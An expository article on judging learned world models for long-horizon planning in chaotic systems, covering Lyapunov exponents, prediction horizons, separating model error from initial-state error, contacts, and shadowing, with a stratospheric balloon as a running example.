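# Judging learned world models for long-horizon planning when exact prediction fails

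## What a world model is for, and why its exact predictions fail

A world model is a learned simulator that takes a state or history and an action and predicts what comes next. Engineers fit one to recorded data so that an agent, such as a robot or an automatic controller, can try actions in simulation before taking them in reality. The idea is old in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. An equally old weakness is that errors grow as the simulation runs. In a chaotic environment they grow exponentially, and after a limited time the simulated course of events bears no relation to the real one, however good the model.

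A stratospheric balloon steers only by climbing or sinking into a layer where the wind blows in a useful direction. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, cite balloon control as a standard case of control under chaos. Suppose a balloon must stay near a ground station for three months, and its designers have two candidate rules for the controller. One rule changes altitude as soon as the balloon begins to drift, while the other waits, which saves power. No model can predict the wind over the station at noon ten weeks from now, so no model can predict where the balloon will be then under either rule. The designers must still choose a rule. What should they check about a model before using it to make that choice?

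### Policies, rollouts and plans

Both of the balloon's rules are policies, which are rules that map what the agent has observed to an action. Zhu, in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), writes the agent's history of observations and actions as $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The policy supplies an action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and the model supplies the next observation, $o_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)$, where $\sim$ means a random draw from a distribution. Alternating the two gives a rollout, a simulated trajectory made by feeding the model's own outputs back into it. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists many-step rollout and use in decisions among the properties that separate a world model from other predictors. During a rollout, each output carries a small error into the next input, and the errors compound.

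Planning means choosing actions by comparing rollouts. An agent can do this at every step, or it can train a policy on simulated experience and then follow it.

An agent acting in open loop follows a fixed plan without new observations, whereas one acting in closed loop chooses each action after observing the result of the last. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate the danger of acting in open loop with two states that differ by the smallest amount a computer's number format can represent. Under the same open-loop policy, the agent reaches the goal from one state but fails from the other. The usual remedy is feedback. In model predictive control, for example, the agent plans some steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result, and plans again, so prediction errors have less time to build up.

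Feedback helps the balloon once it is in the air. It does not help the designers, who want to compare the two policies before launch, when there is nothing yet to observe. The observations to which each policy reacts over the three months must then come out of the model too. (The same words have another sense in writing on evaluation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, call an evaluation open-loop if the model predicts from a real history, and closed-loop if the policy acts on histories that the model itself has generated.)

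### Models that take actions as input

Some models called world models could not serve the designers. Yu and colleagues distinguish a broad sense of the term, which covers any model that predicts or generates future states, from a narrow sense, which requires the model to take actions as input and to support reasoning about what would happen under each. Among the examples in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), the video generator Sora, used as a forecaster, only continues a scene, while the driving model GAIA-1 predicts images from text and action inputs. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) excludes from its definition models that only generate plausible futures.

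A model that only continues a video or a time series learns what usually follows, given how the people or agents in the recording tended to act. Zhu describes it as averaging over the behaviours in the data. It estimates $P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t)$, the distribution of the next $H$ observations given the history, but a planner needs $P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t, do(a_{t:t+H-1}))$, where *do* means that the agent sets the actions.

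Adding the action as an input is not quite enough to get from one to the other. Imagine that past operators, going by a weather bulletin missing from the logs, sent their balloons up only before calm spells. Calm then follows ascent in the data, and a model fitted to them will credit the ascent with the calm. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) therefore assumes conditions that rule such cases out, and then measures a planner by its regret:

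$$\operatorname{Reg}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\mu(X, a^\star(X)) - \sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\,\mu(X,a)\Big]$$

Here $X$ is the scene, $\mu(X,a)$ is the expected utility of taking action $a$ in it, and $a^\star(X)$ is the best action available. Regret is the utility the planner loses on average by not always taking the best action. Since $\mu$ is an average over possible outcomes, no term in the formula measures the distance between a predicted future and the actual one. A model that predicted every individual future wrongly but got these averages right would still let the planner choose the best action every time.

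### Chaos in three equations

A very small system is enough to show why individual futures are out of reach. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced the motion of a fluid layer heated from below to three equations, in which a dot marks a rate of change:

$$\dot x = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \dot y = rx - y - xz, \qquad \dot z = xy - bz$$

The variable $x$ is proportional to the intensity of the convection, $y$ to the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and $z$ to the departure of the vertical temperature profile from a straight line. Lorenz set $\sigma = 10$, $b = 8/3$ and $r = 28$, which are still the standard values. The equations contain no randomness and no actions, though an agent could act on the system by adjusting $r$, which measures the strength of the heating.

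Lorenz started the system close to rest and computed it in steps of 0.01 time units. For about 1,650 steps, it oscillated with slowly growing amplitude. After that, $y$ changed sign at irregular intervals, as the state made one or more circuits on one side before crossing to the other.

*Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) shows pairs of runs that start $10^{-5}$, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ apart. In every pair, the distance grows exponentially until the two states are about as far apart as the system allows, then levels off. Starting a hundred times closer delays the leveling off by only about five time units, or seven circuits.

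Lorenz found the mechanism by looking at the peak value of $z$ in each circuit, which almost exactly determines the next peak. In an idealised version, with peaks rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a value $M$ becomes $2M$ if it is below one half and $2 - 2M$ if it is above. The second formula keeps the values in range, but a small error in $M$ doubles with every circuit. After fifty circuits, an error in the fifteenth decimal place has grown as large as $M$ itself.

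Stretching of this kind is one ingredient of chaos. By the definition in the Complexity Science Doctoral Training Centre's *Chaos in continuous-time dynamical systems*, a set of lecture notes, a system is chaotic if it is deterministic, if its long-term behaviour never settles into repetition, and if nearby trajectories separate exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of that separation. With $\delta(t)$ for the gap between two trajectories at time $t$, the largest exponent is

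$$\lambda_{\max} = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\|\delta(0)\|\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\|\delta(t)\|}{\|\delta(0)\|}$$

A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension, and a positive one signals chaos. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) puts the largest exponent of the Lorenz system at 0.906 ± 0.001, so a small error nearly triples every 1.1 time units. Young's *Mathematical theory of Lyapunov exponents* (2013) points out that the exponent describes trajectories only while they are very close together.

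The three exponents of the Lorenz system sum to $-41/3$, the constant rate at which the equations shrink any small volume of states. The squeezing is thus much stronger than the stretching, and it draws trajectories toward an attractor, the set of states a system settles into and keeps moving through. If a trajectory $u(t)$ starts near enough to an attractor $A$, then $\operatorname{dist}(u(t), A) \to 0$. The Lorenz attractor has two lobes, a finite extent and zero volume.

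An invariant measure is a distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged. If $\Phi_t$ carries each state forward by a time $t$, the measure $\nu$ is invariant when $\nu(\Phi_t^{-1}(B)) = \nu(B)$ for every set of states $B$. Scatter a cloud of points according to $\nu$ and let them all move; every point changes place and the cloud keeps its shape. The system is ergodic if the dynamics do not divide the states that $\nu$ covers into separate parts with no traffic between them. Averages over time then equal averages over $\nu$, for any continuous quantity $q$:

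$$\int q\,d\nu = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T q(u(t))\,dt$$

Ergodicity guarantees this equality only for $\nu$-almost every starting point, which is a weak guarantee when $\nu$ is concentrated on a set of zero volume. For the Lorenz equations, the equality holds from almost every starting point near the attractor in the ordinary sense of volume. *The Lorenz attractor is mixing*, by Luzzatto, Melbourne and Paccaut, states this theorem, which work by Warwick Tucker completed. The paper also proves that the attractor is mixing, which means that in the long run, knowing the region where a trajectory began doesn't help predict which region it is in now. Two runs still trace out the same shape long after they diverge, as an illustration in *Linear response in neuronal networks* (2019) shows.

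Few of the systems an agent will meet have such a theorem. Young notes that some attractors have no measure of this kind, and that proving one exists for a given system is usually very hard, although random noise tends to simplify matters. For weather, traffic or a robot's workshop, stable long-run averages are an assumption.

### Where the errors come from

Chaos amplifies errors but does not supply them. There are four sources, and the standard control equations, as Zhu gives them, help to keep them apart:

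$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad o_t = g(s_t, v_t)$$

The true state is $s_t$, the disturbance $w_t$ is randomness in the environment itself, and $v_t$ is measurement noise.

Measurement noise makes the initial state uncertain. Better instruments reduce this error, and so does a filter that combines past readings with the model's predictions. Training reduces it only by giving the filter a better model. This error alone is enough to limit weather forecasts. Lorenz concluded that if the atmosphere is as nonperiodic as it looks, no method can predict its distant future without exact knowledge of its present state.

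Model error is the difference between the learned $f$ and the true one. Training reduces this error, and more data and better architectures reduce it further, but not to zero. In a chaotic system, the remaining error adds a new displacement at each step, which the dynamics then magnify.

Training cannot teach a model to predict random events in the environment exactly. A model can learn how often gusts of a given strength occur, but not when the next one will come. Chaos does not require randomness, though people often confuse the two because both prevent exact prediction. Young remarks that most realistic systems combine deterministic and random laws.

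The last source is unobserved state, where even perfect sensors would not provide enough information to determine $s_t$. The balloon does not measure the wind two hundred kilometres away, and a more precise gauge on board would not change that. Training helps in part, because a model with a memory can learn to infer from the history some of what the latest observation leaves out and represent the rest as a probability distribution over states, $p(s_t \mid h_t)$.

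### Why a failed prediction decides nothing

Pointwise prediction means predicting the state at each future moment and scoring the prediction by its distance from the actual state. It is an excellent test of a model up to a time that depends on the Lyapunov exponent, the initial error and the tolerance. After that, it no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones.

Lorenz proposed to find the limits of prediction by comparing pairs of numerical solutions with nearly identical starts. Take one solution of such a pair as the world and the other as a world model. The model is perfect, since its equations are the world's own. Yet with a start that is wrong by $10^{-5}$ it fails the pointwise test within about twenty time units. Beside it, put a second model that ignores its input and always returns the long-run mean state $m$. This one is useless for planning, because every policy comes out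 the same. It fails the test too, but by a smaller margin. Let $X$ be the true state at some late time and $Y$ the perfect model's prediction of it. By then the two runs have lost all connection and behave like independent draws from the invariant measure, so that

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|X-m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|Y-m\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-m\|^2$$

The constant model's mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}\|X-m\|^2$, exactly half as much. Ranking the two models by long-range accuracy would therefore favour the useless constant one, and training a model to minimise squared error at that range would push it towards the same constant prediction. A developer who blames chaos for a failed ten-week forecast may be right, but a bad model would fail too, so the failure alone isn't evidence of chaos.

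Other properties of the model can still be checked. It may have a trajectory that starts from a slightly different state and stays close to the observed one. Its probability forecasts can be compared with how often the events occur. The averages and extremes of a long rollout can be compared with those of the world, and they should shift correctly when outside conditions change. For the two balloon policies, the model may predict roughly the right number of hours near the station for each, or at least rank the better policy first.

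## Measuring how far ahead exact prediction reaches

An evaluator first names the quantity the decision depends on. For the balloon's designers, this is the distance from the ground station, since the two rules will differ in how many hours the balloon spends within range. The evaluator then sets a tolerance, the largest error in that quantity that would leave the decision unchanged. If the radio link reaches 50 kilometres, an error of 5 kilometres in the balloon's position will rarely matter, but an error of 50 kilometres nearly always will.

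The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast's error exceeds the tolerance, and it can be measured without theory. The evaluator starts the model from many recorded moments not used in training, feeds it the actions the agent took, and records when each forecast's error first exceeds the tolerance. Coarse and fine quantities need separate measurements because a model may predict the prevailing wind correctly for a week but get the gusts wrong within an hour, and an error averaged over both would not accurately describe either.

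Some models return a block of several steps per call, so errors compound from call to call. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, therefore counts calls. A rollout of $H$ steps in blocks of $K$ takes at most $\lceil H/K \rceil$ calls. *WorldArena 2.0* also warns that a step limit in a configuration file is not a measured horizon.

A model with low error after one step can still plan badly over long horizons, so one-step error is not a substitute for testing longer forecasts. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three saved versions of one world model, scoring each against the assumption that nothing moves. Their one-step errors spanned a sevenfold range, yet at the longer planning horizons the two most accurate versions planned worse than a control that acted at random.

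A horizon can also be defined by decisions, as the most distant target for which a model still reliably ranks an expert's actions above random alternatives. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested this by comparing the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives at each point of a successful demonstration. With five-step rollouts, no model reliably ranked the expert's steps higher when the target was the end of the task. On six tasks the range reached 20 steps, the longest distance tested, so the true range on those tasks may be longer.

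### From an exponent to a horizon

If the model is perfect and only the starting state is slightly wrong, the Lyapunov exponent gives a rough horizon in advance. An initial error $\delta_0$ grows on average as $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest exponent. Setting this equal to the tolerance $\epsilon$ and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\epsilon}{\delta_0}$$

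For the Lorenz equations of 1963, $\lambda$ is about 0.906. With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 10, the horizon is $\ln(10{,}000)/0.906$, or about 10.2 time units. An instrument a thousand times more precise adds only $\ln(1000)/0.906$, or about 7.6 units, and the next thousandfold improvement adds the same amount.

The formula is least accurate near the end of the forecast, because a tolerance of 10 is a sizeable part of the attractor's width and errors that large no longer grow exponentially. If the tolerance were wider than the whole attractor, no forecast that stayed on the attractor could exceed it, but the formula would still give a finite time.

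### Errors added at every step

A learned model also makes a fresh error at each step. Let $\lambda$ now be the exponent per step, and let the model add an error of size $\zeta$ each time. In the worst case, where all the errors point the same way, the total after $T$ steps is

$$\delta_T = \delta_0 e^{\lambda T} + \zeta\sum_{s=0}^{T-1} e^{\lambda s}, \qquad
\sum_{s=0}^{T-1} e^{\lambda s} =
\begin{cases}
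\dfrac{e^{\lambda T}-1}{e^{\lambda}-1}, & \lambda>0\\[2mm]
T, & \lambda=0\\[1mm]
\dfrac{1-e^{\lambda T}}{1-e^{\lambda}}, & \lambda<0
\end{cases}$$

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) uses this sum to bound how far a model's error can change between situations that a symmetry relates, but the same algebra applies to any error added at every step. Errors grow exponentially in an expanding direction ($\lambda>0$) and simply add up in a neutral one ($\lambda=0$). In a contracting direction ($\lambda<0$), the total levels off. For example, if the dynamics shrink each error to three quarters of its size per step, the total from per-step errors never exceeds $4\zeta$.

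If a model of the same Lorenz system takes steps of 0.01 time units and errs by 0.00001 per step, its errors have the same effect over a long forecast as an extra initial error of $0.00001/(e^{0.00906}-1)$, about 0.0011. The horizon falls from 10.2 to about 9.3 time units. The thousandfold better instrument now adds about 0.7 units instead of 7.6, because the model has become the larger source of error. An evaluator should know which source is larger before anyone pays for better sensors.

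Even in a chaotic system, errors in some quantities don't grow exponentially. If the real dynamics conserve a quantity such as energy, and the model changes it by at most $\eta$ per step, then the model's error in that quantity is at most $T\eta$ after $T$ steps. Wang also trained a model on an artificial system with chaotic and contracting parts. Forecasts of the chaotic part stayed within tolerance for 3 to 10 steps, depending on the tolerance chosen, while forecasts of the contracting part did so for all 90 steps of the test.

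### Computing exponents from a learned model

For a learned model, the exponents come from its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. Automatic differentiation supplies this matrix for any neural network with smooth outputs. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) sets out the calculation for an LSTM, a type of network with memory:

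1. Run the model on its own outputs and discard the first stretch, so that the state settles onto the attractor.
2. Attach a set of perpendicular unit vectors to the state, and multiply them by the Jacobian at each step.
3. Every few steps, factor the resulting matrix into $QR$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $R$ is upper triangular. Record the logarithms of the diagonal entries of $R$, and continue from $Q$.
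4. Add up the logarithms for each direction and divide by the elapsed time.

*Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states* (2026) explains that without the factoring, all the vectors would collapse onto the fastest-growing direction and the other exponents would be lost. The same paper notes that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave the exponents unchanged, so a model that works in its own internal variables can still yield the exponents of the physical system.

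If the model takes actions as input, its Lyapunov exponents must be calculated for the model and policy together. A policy that corrects deviations can turn an expanding direction into a contracting one. A model with memory also has exponents for its memory variables, and these exponents don't correspond to anything in the world.

### Why the horizon varies from start to start

A Lyapunov exponent is an average over the whole attractor, but a single forecast covers only part of it. *How to test for partially predictable chaos* (2016) measured the stretching at each small step along a Lorenz trajectory and found that the values varied widely around the long-run average. *Characteristic distributions of finite-time Lyapunov exponents* reports that the exponent can even be negative over a finite segment of a chaotic trajectory, and that the spread of values depends on the segment's length. *Time-Lagged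 Recurrence* (2024) finds that short forecasts of the Lorenz system are least reliable in the region where trajectories switch from one lobe to the other.

The balloon's designers should therefore ask for the distribution of horizons over many starts. One useful figure is the time for which 90% of forecasts stay accurate, which may be much shorter than the average horizon. *Forecast error growth* (2024) does this for weather, using histograms of the time at which forecast errors first pass various thresholds. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* includes the threshold in the definition of the finite-time exponent, so that the exponent describes error growth well beyond the infinitesimal range.

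### Testing the formula on learned models

Wang trained a plain neural network to predict one step of the Lorenz system, then started pairs of rollouts from slightly different states and measured how long they took to separate. The time rose linearly with the logarithm of the initial precision ($R^2$ between 0.975 and 0.995), as the formula predicts. The slopes from three training runs implied exponents of 0.895, 0.919 and 0.977, within 1 to 8 per cent of the true value. This agreement is informative because Wang trained the network only on single steps, and a network can predict those well while getting the long-run rate of separation wrong. On the Rössler system, whose exponent is much smaller, the error in the rate was about 44 per cent after brief training and about 8 per cent after fuller training.

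The formula failed on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a plane. Away from the walls, small differences in state barely grow or shrink, so $\lambda$ is close to zero and the formula divides by a number near zero. The exponents were almost useless for predicting the rollouts ($R^2 = 0.02$).

Wang then audited public models that other groups had trained, mainly those of TD-MPC2, a reinforcement-learning system that plans with a learned model. Wang computed each model's exponent under its own policy and compared the horizon predicted by the formula with the time when the model actually departed from the simulator. Results from the first 15 models suggested that the formula worked wherever the exponent was large, but this pattern did not hold when Wang extended the audit to 84 models. Half of them had no clearly positive exponent, so the formula gave no horizon. Among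 the other 42, only 11 had a measured horizon within a factor of 1.5 of the predicted one. In 25 of the 42, the forecast typically failed within three steps because the model's ordinary one-step error was already close to the tolerance. The formula was much more accurate for the 15 models whose forecasts lasted five steps or more, with a median ratio of measured to predicted horizon of 0.94, though Wang chose the five-step cutoff after seeing the results.

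Among TD-MPC2 models from 1 million to 317 million parameters, the accuracy of the predicted horizon did not improve steadily with size. For V-JEPA 2-AC, a far larger robot model from Meta, the exponent implied a horizon of about nine steps, but on recorded robot data the error exceeded the tolerance at the first step. Wang points out that the tolerance, carried over from the smaller models, was too tight for V-JEPA 2-AC's internal variables. The exponent gives only the rate at which errors grow, so measuring their size requires comparing predictions with real outcomes.

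A prediction horizon can still help an agent decide when to observe a system. Wang simulated an agent that forecasts a chaotic system and may observe its true state only a limited number of times. The system was Lorenz-96, a ring of 40 variables that all obey the same equation. The same model made all the forecasts, but the interval between observations was set using an exponent from one of two networks. One network was built to respect the symmetry of the ring. The other was an ordinary dense network that predicted single steps about as well but overstated the exponent roughly threefold. With the dense network's exponent, the agent observed too often, used up its observations, and had to forecast the rest of the episode without them. Over 20 training runs, the forecast error exceeded the tolerance in a median of 63 per cent of steps, against 10 per cent with the symmetric network's exponent.

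An episode of $L$ steps with a true horizon of $H$ needs about $(L-H)/H$ observations, and an exponent $c$ times too large multiplies that number by $c$. For an episode of 2,000 steps and a horizon of 100, tripling the exponent increases the number of observations from 19 to 57. An agent can avoid this without symmetry by correcting its horizon against measured forecasts. When Wang did this for the dense network, nearly all of the gap between it and the symmetric network closed, though the symmetric network needed no such data.

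Other uses gave mixed results. On simulated running robots, a monitor whose checking interval came from the audit detected a frozen motor in every training run. On Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum, the best planning depth was about half the predicted horizon, and planning at twice the horizon always failed.

The word "certified" in Wang's title overstates what most of these experiments show. Wang derives a guaranteed horizon from the model's Jacobians, but the guarantee is tight only for systems that stretch and squeeze uniformly everywhere, and the method returns no guarantee for the Lorenz system. A separate guarantee, that a model's error is the same in every rotated or shifted version of a situation, requires the real dynamics to have exactly that symmetry, which wind over a mountain range lacks. The experiments ran on one or two graphics processors, many with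 only three training runs, so they support the formula as a guide for small systems, but its value for large models remains doubtful.

### Telling chaos from model error

A model's prediction errors can grow exponentially even when the world is not chaotic, because the model can amplify errors that the world would not. *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tests world models in simple isolated environments, found exponential error growth in a model called MoSim and attributed it to accumulating errors that the model did not correct.

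Twin runs of the real system help show whether forecast error comes from the model or from measurement error in the starting state. The evaluator runs the system twice with the same actions, from starts that differ by about the measurement error, and records how fast the runs separate. This is possible with a laboratory robot, because engineers can reset it and repeat the actions. The evaluator then plots the distance between the twins and the model's forecast error on the same chart, with a logarithmic vertical axis. A perfect model's error would grow like the distance between the twins, so if the error rises above that distance, the model is at fault. For the Lorenz model that errs by 0.00001 per step, the two curves would start together and then run parallel, with the model's error about 2.1 times as large. The early part of the chart matters most, because both curves later level off at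 the same height.

Meteorologists cannot run the atmosphere twice, and they cannot rely on finding near-identical days in the global record, because an old estimate found that forecasting this way would need about $10^{30}$ years of data. They therefore run pairs of simulations, or twins, in a trusted simulator, as *Forecast error growth* does with pairs of forecasts from a numerical weather model. The twins should differ in everything the agent does not observe, including the small-scale wind between its sensors.

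A learned model cannot replace the simulator in this measurement, because it can understate how fast small errors grow. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the separation between twin runs in the weather model GraphCast doubled about once a day from the third day on, but the runs lacked the rapid early growth of small-scale errors seen in detailed physical models. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. In a version of Lorenz-96 with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained on the slow variables alone, at widely spaced times, had an error-growth exponent about eight times too small. Twin runs inside that network would make the system look far more predictable than it is, and the evaluator would blame the model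 for errors caused by chaos.

Yet this network's forecast error for the slow variables was about one-seventh that of a network trained on all the variables, even though the second network's exponent was nearly right. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the first network had learned the average effect of the fast motions without their rapid error growth. An evaluator who needs only a coarse quantity should therefore trust the horizon measured for that quantity over any exponent.

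Twin runs show that the model has erred, but it is harder to tell how much of the error in a particular forecast came from the model and how much from its starting state. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, corrected GraphCast's ten-day forecasts for 36 dates after the fact. Adjusting only the starting state cut the forecast loss by 79 per cent, and adjusting only the model's weights cut it by 76 per cent, so a good fit cannot show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if those changes also improved the forecasts of a second model, Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, the corrected starting states alone reduced error in a standard pressure-related measure by 31 per cent for GraphCast and 21 per cent for Pangu-Weather. Without the rule, the reductions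 were 79 and 14 per cent, which suggests that much of the original correction had compensated for faults peculiar to GraphCast. Corrections that compensate for errors shared by both models can still pass this check.

### Contacts and other sudden changes

Lyapunov exponents describe how errors grow under smooth motion, and they can mislead where the motion jumps. Suppose a ball hits a wall at speed $v$ and bounces straight back at the same speed. If the model predicts the impact a hundredth of a second late, its velocity is wrong by $2v$ for that hundredth of a second, however small its error was before. Afterward the velocity is right again and the position is only slightly off. A test based on velocity would put the prediction horizon at the impact, even though the forecast remains good for most purposes.

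A gripper may catch the handle of a cup or miss it by a millimetre, and the two futures then have little in common. Jacobians computed along a rollout in which the gripper catches the handle give no information about the miss. *World Action Planner* (2026) observes that a video model can be accurate almost everywhere and still predict one contact that doesn't happen, which is enough to change which of two actions looks better. Small errors in the timing of contacts also accumulate over a rollout, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes. Friction can reduce errors instead. On a task in *SmallWorlds* with a spinning object, the forecast error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

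For such tasks, the evaluator should score contacts as events, recording whether each one happened and how far off its predicted timing was, and should measure the horizon separately for forecasts with and without a contact. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) adjusts the horizon during use. Its robot controller draws several predictions at each step and stops the rollout when they disagree by more than a set amount, which happens sooner after a collision than in steady motion. This method detects only the contacts that the model is uncertain about. If every sample shows the gripper catching the handle, the rollout continues even if the real gripper would have missed.

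## Testing whether a model trajectory can follow the real one

A forecast from the measured state can fail because the measurement was slightly off or because the model is wrong. One way to tell these causes apart is to let the start move. A trajectory of one system shadows a trajectory of another if it stays close to it, usually from a slightly different start. The evaluator searches the states near the measured one for the start from which the model stays closest to the record. The shadowing time is the longest time for which any model trajectory stays within a stated distance $\delta$ of the observed one:

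$$\tau_\delta = \max_{x_0}\ \max\{\,T : \|x_t - y_t\| \le \delta \ \text{ for all } t \le T\,\}$$

Here $y_t$ is the recorded state and $x_t$ is the state the model reaches from the start $x_0$.

Suppose the balloon model's forecasts stay within 5 kilometres of the truth for two days. If its shadowing time at that tolerance is ten days, a better estimate of the starting state could lengthen the forecasts by up to eight days. If the shadowing time is two and a half days, a better estimate would add half a day at most, and the designers should work on the model instead.

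Mathematicians first studied shadowing to find out whether a computer's rounded solution of a chaotic equation lies near any true solution. Their theorems give the conditions under which a long shadow exists.

### The shadowing lemma

Let $f$ be one step of a deterministic system. An orbit of $f$ satisfies $x_{n+1} = f(x_n)$ exactly. A pseudo-orbit is a sequence $y_0, y_1, \dots$ that satisfies this equation up to a small error at each step, $\|y_{n+1} - f(y_n)\| \le \epsilon$. If a world model errs by at most $\epsilon$ per step, its rollout is a pseudo-orbit of the world. Likewise, the recorded trajectory of the world is a pseudo-orbit of the model.

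The shadowing lemma, due to Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen, applies to uniformly hyperbolic systems. In these systems, small displacements from any state split entirely into directions that the dynamics stretch and directions that they shrink, at rates bounded away from zero everywhere. The lemma guarantees that for every distance $\delta$, some error size $\epsilon$ is small enough that every pseudo-orbit with errors below $\epsilon$ stays within $\delta$ of a true orbit forever.

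The doubling map, $x \mapsto 2x \bmod 1$, is simple enough to prove this in a few lines. Take a pseudo-orbit with errors $|e_n| \le \epsilon$, so that $y_{n+1} = 2y_n + e_n \bmod 1$, and shift each of its points by a weighted sum of the errors still to come:

$$x_n = y_n + s_n, \qquad s_n = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{e_{n+k}}{2^{k+1}}$$

The sum satisfies $2s_n = e_n + s_{n+1}$. Therefore

$$2x_n = 2y_n + e_n + s_{n+1} = y_{n+1} + s_{n+1} = x_{n+1} \pmod 1,$$

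and the shifted points form an exact orbit. Since the weights $\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac18, \dots$ add up to 1, no shift exceeds $\epsilon$, and the true orbit stays within $\epsilon$ of the pseudo-orbit for ever.

A forecast from the same start does far worse. If the true orbit begins exactly at $y_0$, the gap after $n$ steps can reach $(2^n - 1)\epsilon$, which is as large as the whole interval after about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ steps. With errors of one millionth, the gap can grow that large in about 20 steps, while a true orbit from another start, at most one millionth away, would stay close to the model trajectory indefinitely. Finding that start requires knowing every future error. The stretching that ruins the forecast also keeps the correction small, because a tiny shift in the start grows enough to cancel an error many steps later.

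No such foresight is needed in a contracting direction, because old errors decay on their own. The general proof therefore applies the argument above only to the stretching directions.

### Where no shadow exists

In a neutral direction, which neither stretches nor shrinks, errors accumulate and no choice of starting point can cancel them for long. Suppose the world is a rotation, $x \mapsto x + \alpha \bmod 1$, and the model turns slightly too far, $x \mapsto x + \alpha + b \bmod 1$. From an initial gap $d_0$, the gap after $n$ steps is $d_0 + nb$. The model stays within $\delta$ of the real trajectory longest if it starts $\delta$ behind, and it is then $\delta$ ahead after $2\delta/b$ steps. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $b = 0.0001$, it shadows the real trajectory for 200 steps. With the same constant error in the doubling map, the right starting point would keep the gap at 0.0001 forever,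 so the rotation is harder to shadow even though it isn't chaotic.

A continuous-time system that is not at rest always has a neutral direction, the direction of its own motion, because a state displaced along its trajectory follows the same path earlier or later. If a model's storms travel 1 per cent too fast, they are about 2.4 hours ahead after ten days. Shadowing theorems for such systems allow the shadowing trajectory to run slightly fast or slow. An evaluator who cares when the wind changes direction cannot allow this, and should expect a shorter shadowing time.

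A third obstacle, unstable dimension variability, arises when the number of stretching directions differs across the attractor. Suppose one direction halves displacements for 20 steps and then doubles them for the next 20. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search can move the starting state by at most 0.01, which moves the state at step 20 by only about 0.00000001. The search therefore cannot correct an error of 0.00001 made at step 20, and that error grows past the tolerance about ten steps later. Lyapunov exponents can give warning of this problem. Young, Binter and Niehörster (2019), in *Shadowing the rotating annulus. Part I*, cite a 1994 result by Dawson and colleagues that shadowing fails quickly if an exponent measured over finite stretches fluctuates about zero. They expect their own fluid model, with 24,192 variables, to lack long shadows in this mathematical sense, but they also expect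 errors in the model's equations to matter more in practice.

### Shadows with the wrong statistics

A model's rollout can stay close to a true orbit and still have unrealistic long-run averages, because the true orbit may itself be atypical. One example is the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. An ordinary computer stores the number in base two, with 53 significant digits. Doubling moves the digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes one of them, so neither operation involves rounding. The computed sequence is therefore an exact orbit of the map. Yet within about 50 steps no nonzero digits remain, and the sequence stays at 0. Its long-run average is 0, whereas almost every real starting point gives an average of one half.

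Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, call a solution physical if its long-run averages converge and stay the same under almost any small change to its starting point. The Lorenz system has unstable periodic solutions that fail this condition, and these can have nearly the right mean but almost none of the rare events in which $z$ comes near zero. Over three of them, the average of $z$ was between 23.05 and 23.37, compared with 23.67 for a typical solution. The average of $e^{-z^2/2}$, to which only moments with $z$ near zero contribute, was at most $3 \times 10^{-22}$ on the periodic solutions, compared with $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ on a typical one.

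Starting points of this kind fill zero volume, but Chandramoorthy and Wang proved that a shadowing orbit can have a 100 per cent chance of beginning at one. Their example is the tent map, which takes $M$ to $2M$ or $2 - 2M$ and idealises successive peaks of the Lorenz system. Suppose the top of the tent moves from 0.5 to 0.55. A typical orbit of either map spends equal time in equal lengths of the interval, so an orbit of the tilted map spends 55 per cent of its steps to the left of its peak. The orbit of the original map that shadows it is on the left at exactly the same steps, so it spends 55 per cent of its time in the left half, where a typical orbit spends 50 per cent. A histogram of its positions is a jagged fractal instead of a flat line.

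The shadowing orbits are typical if the perturbation only rescales the tent. But histograms computed for three other perturbations were fractal, as in the tilted case, so that case is not an exception among tent maps.

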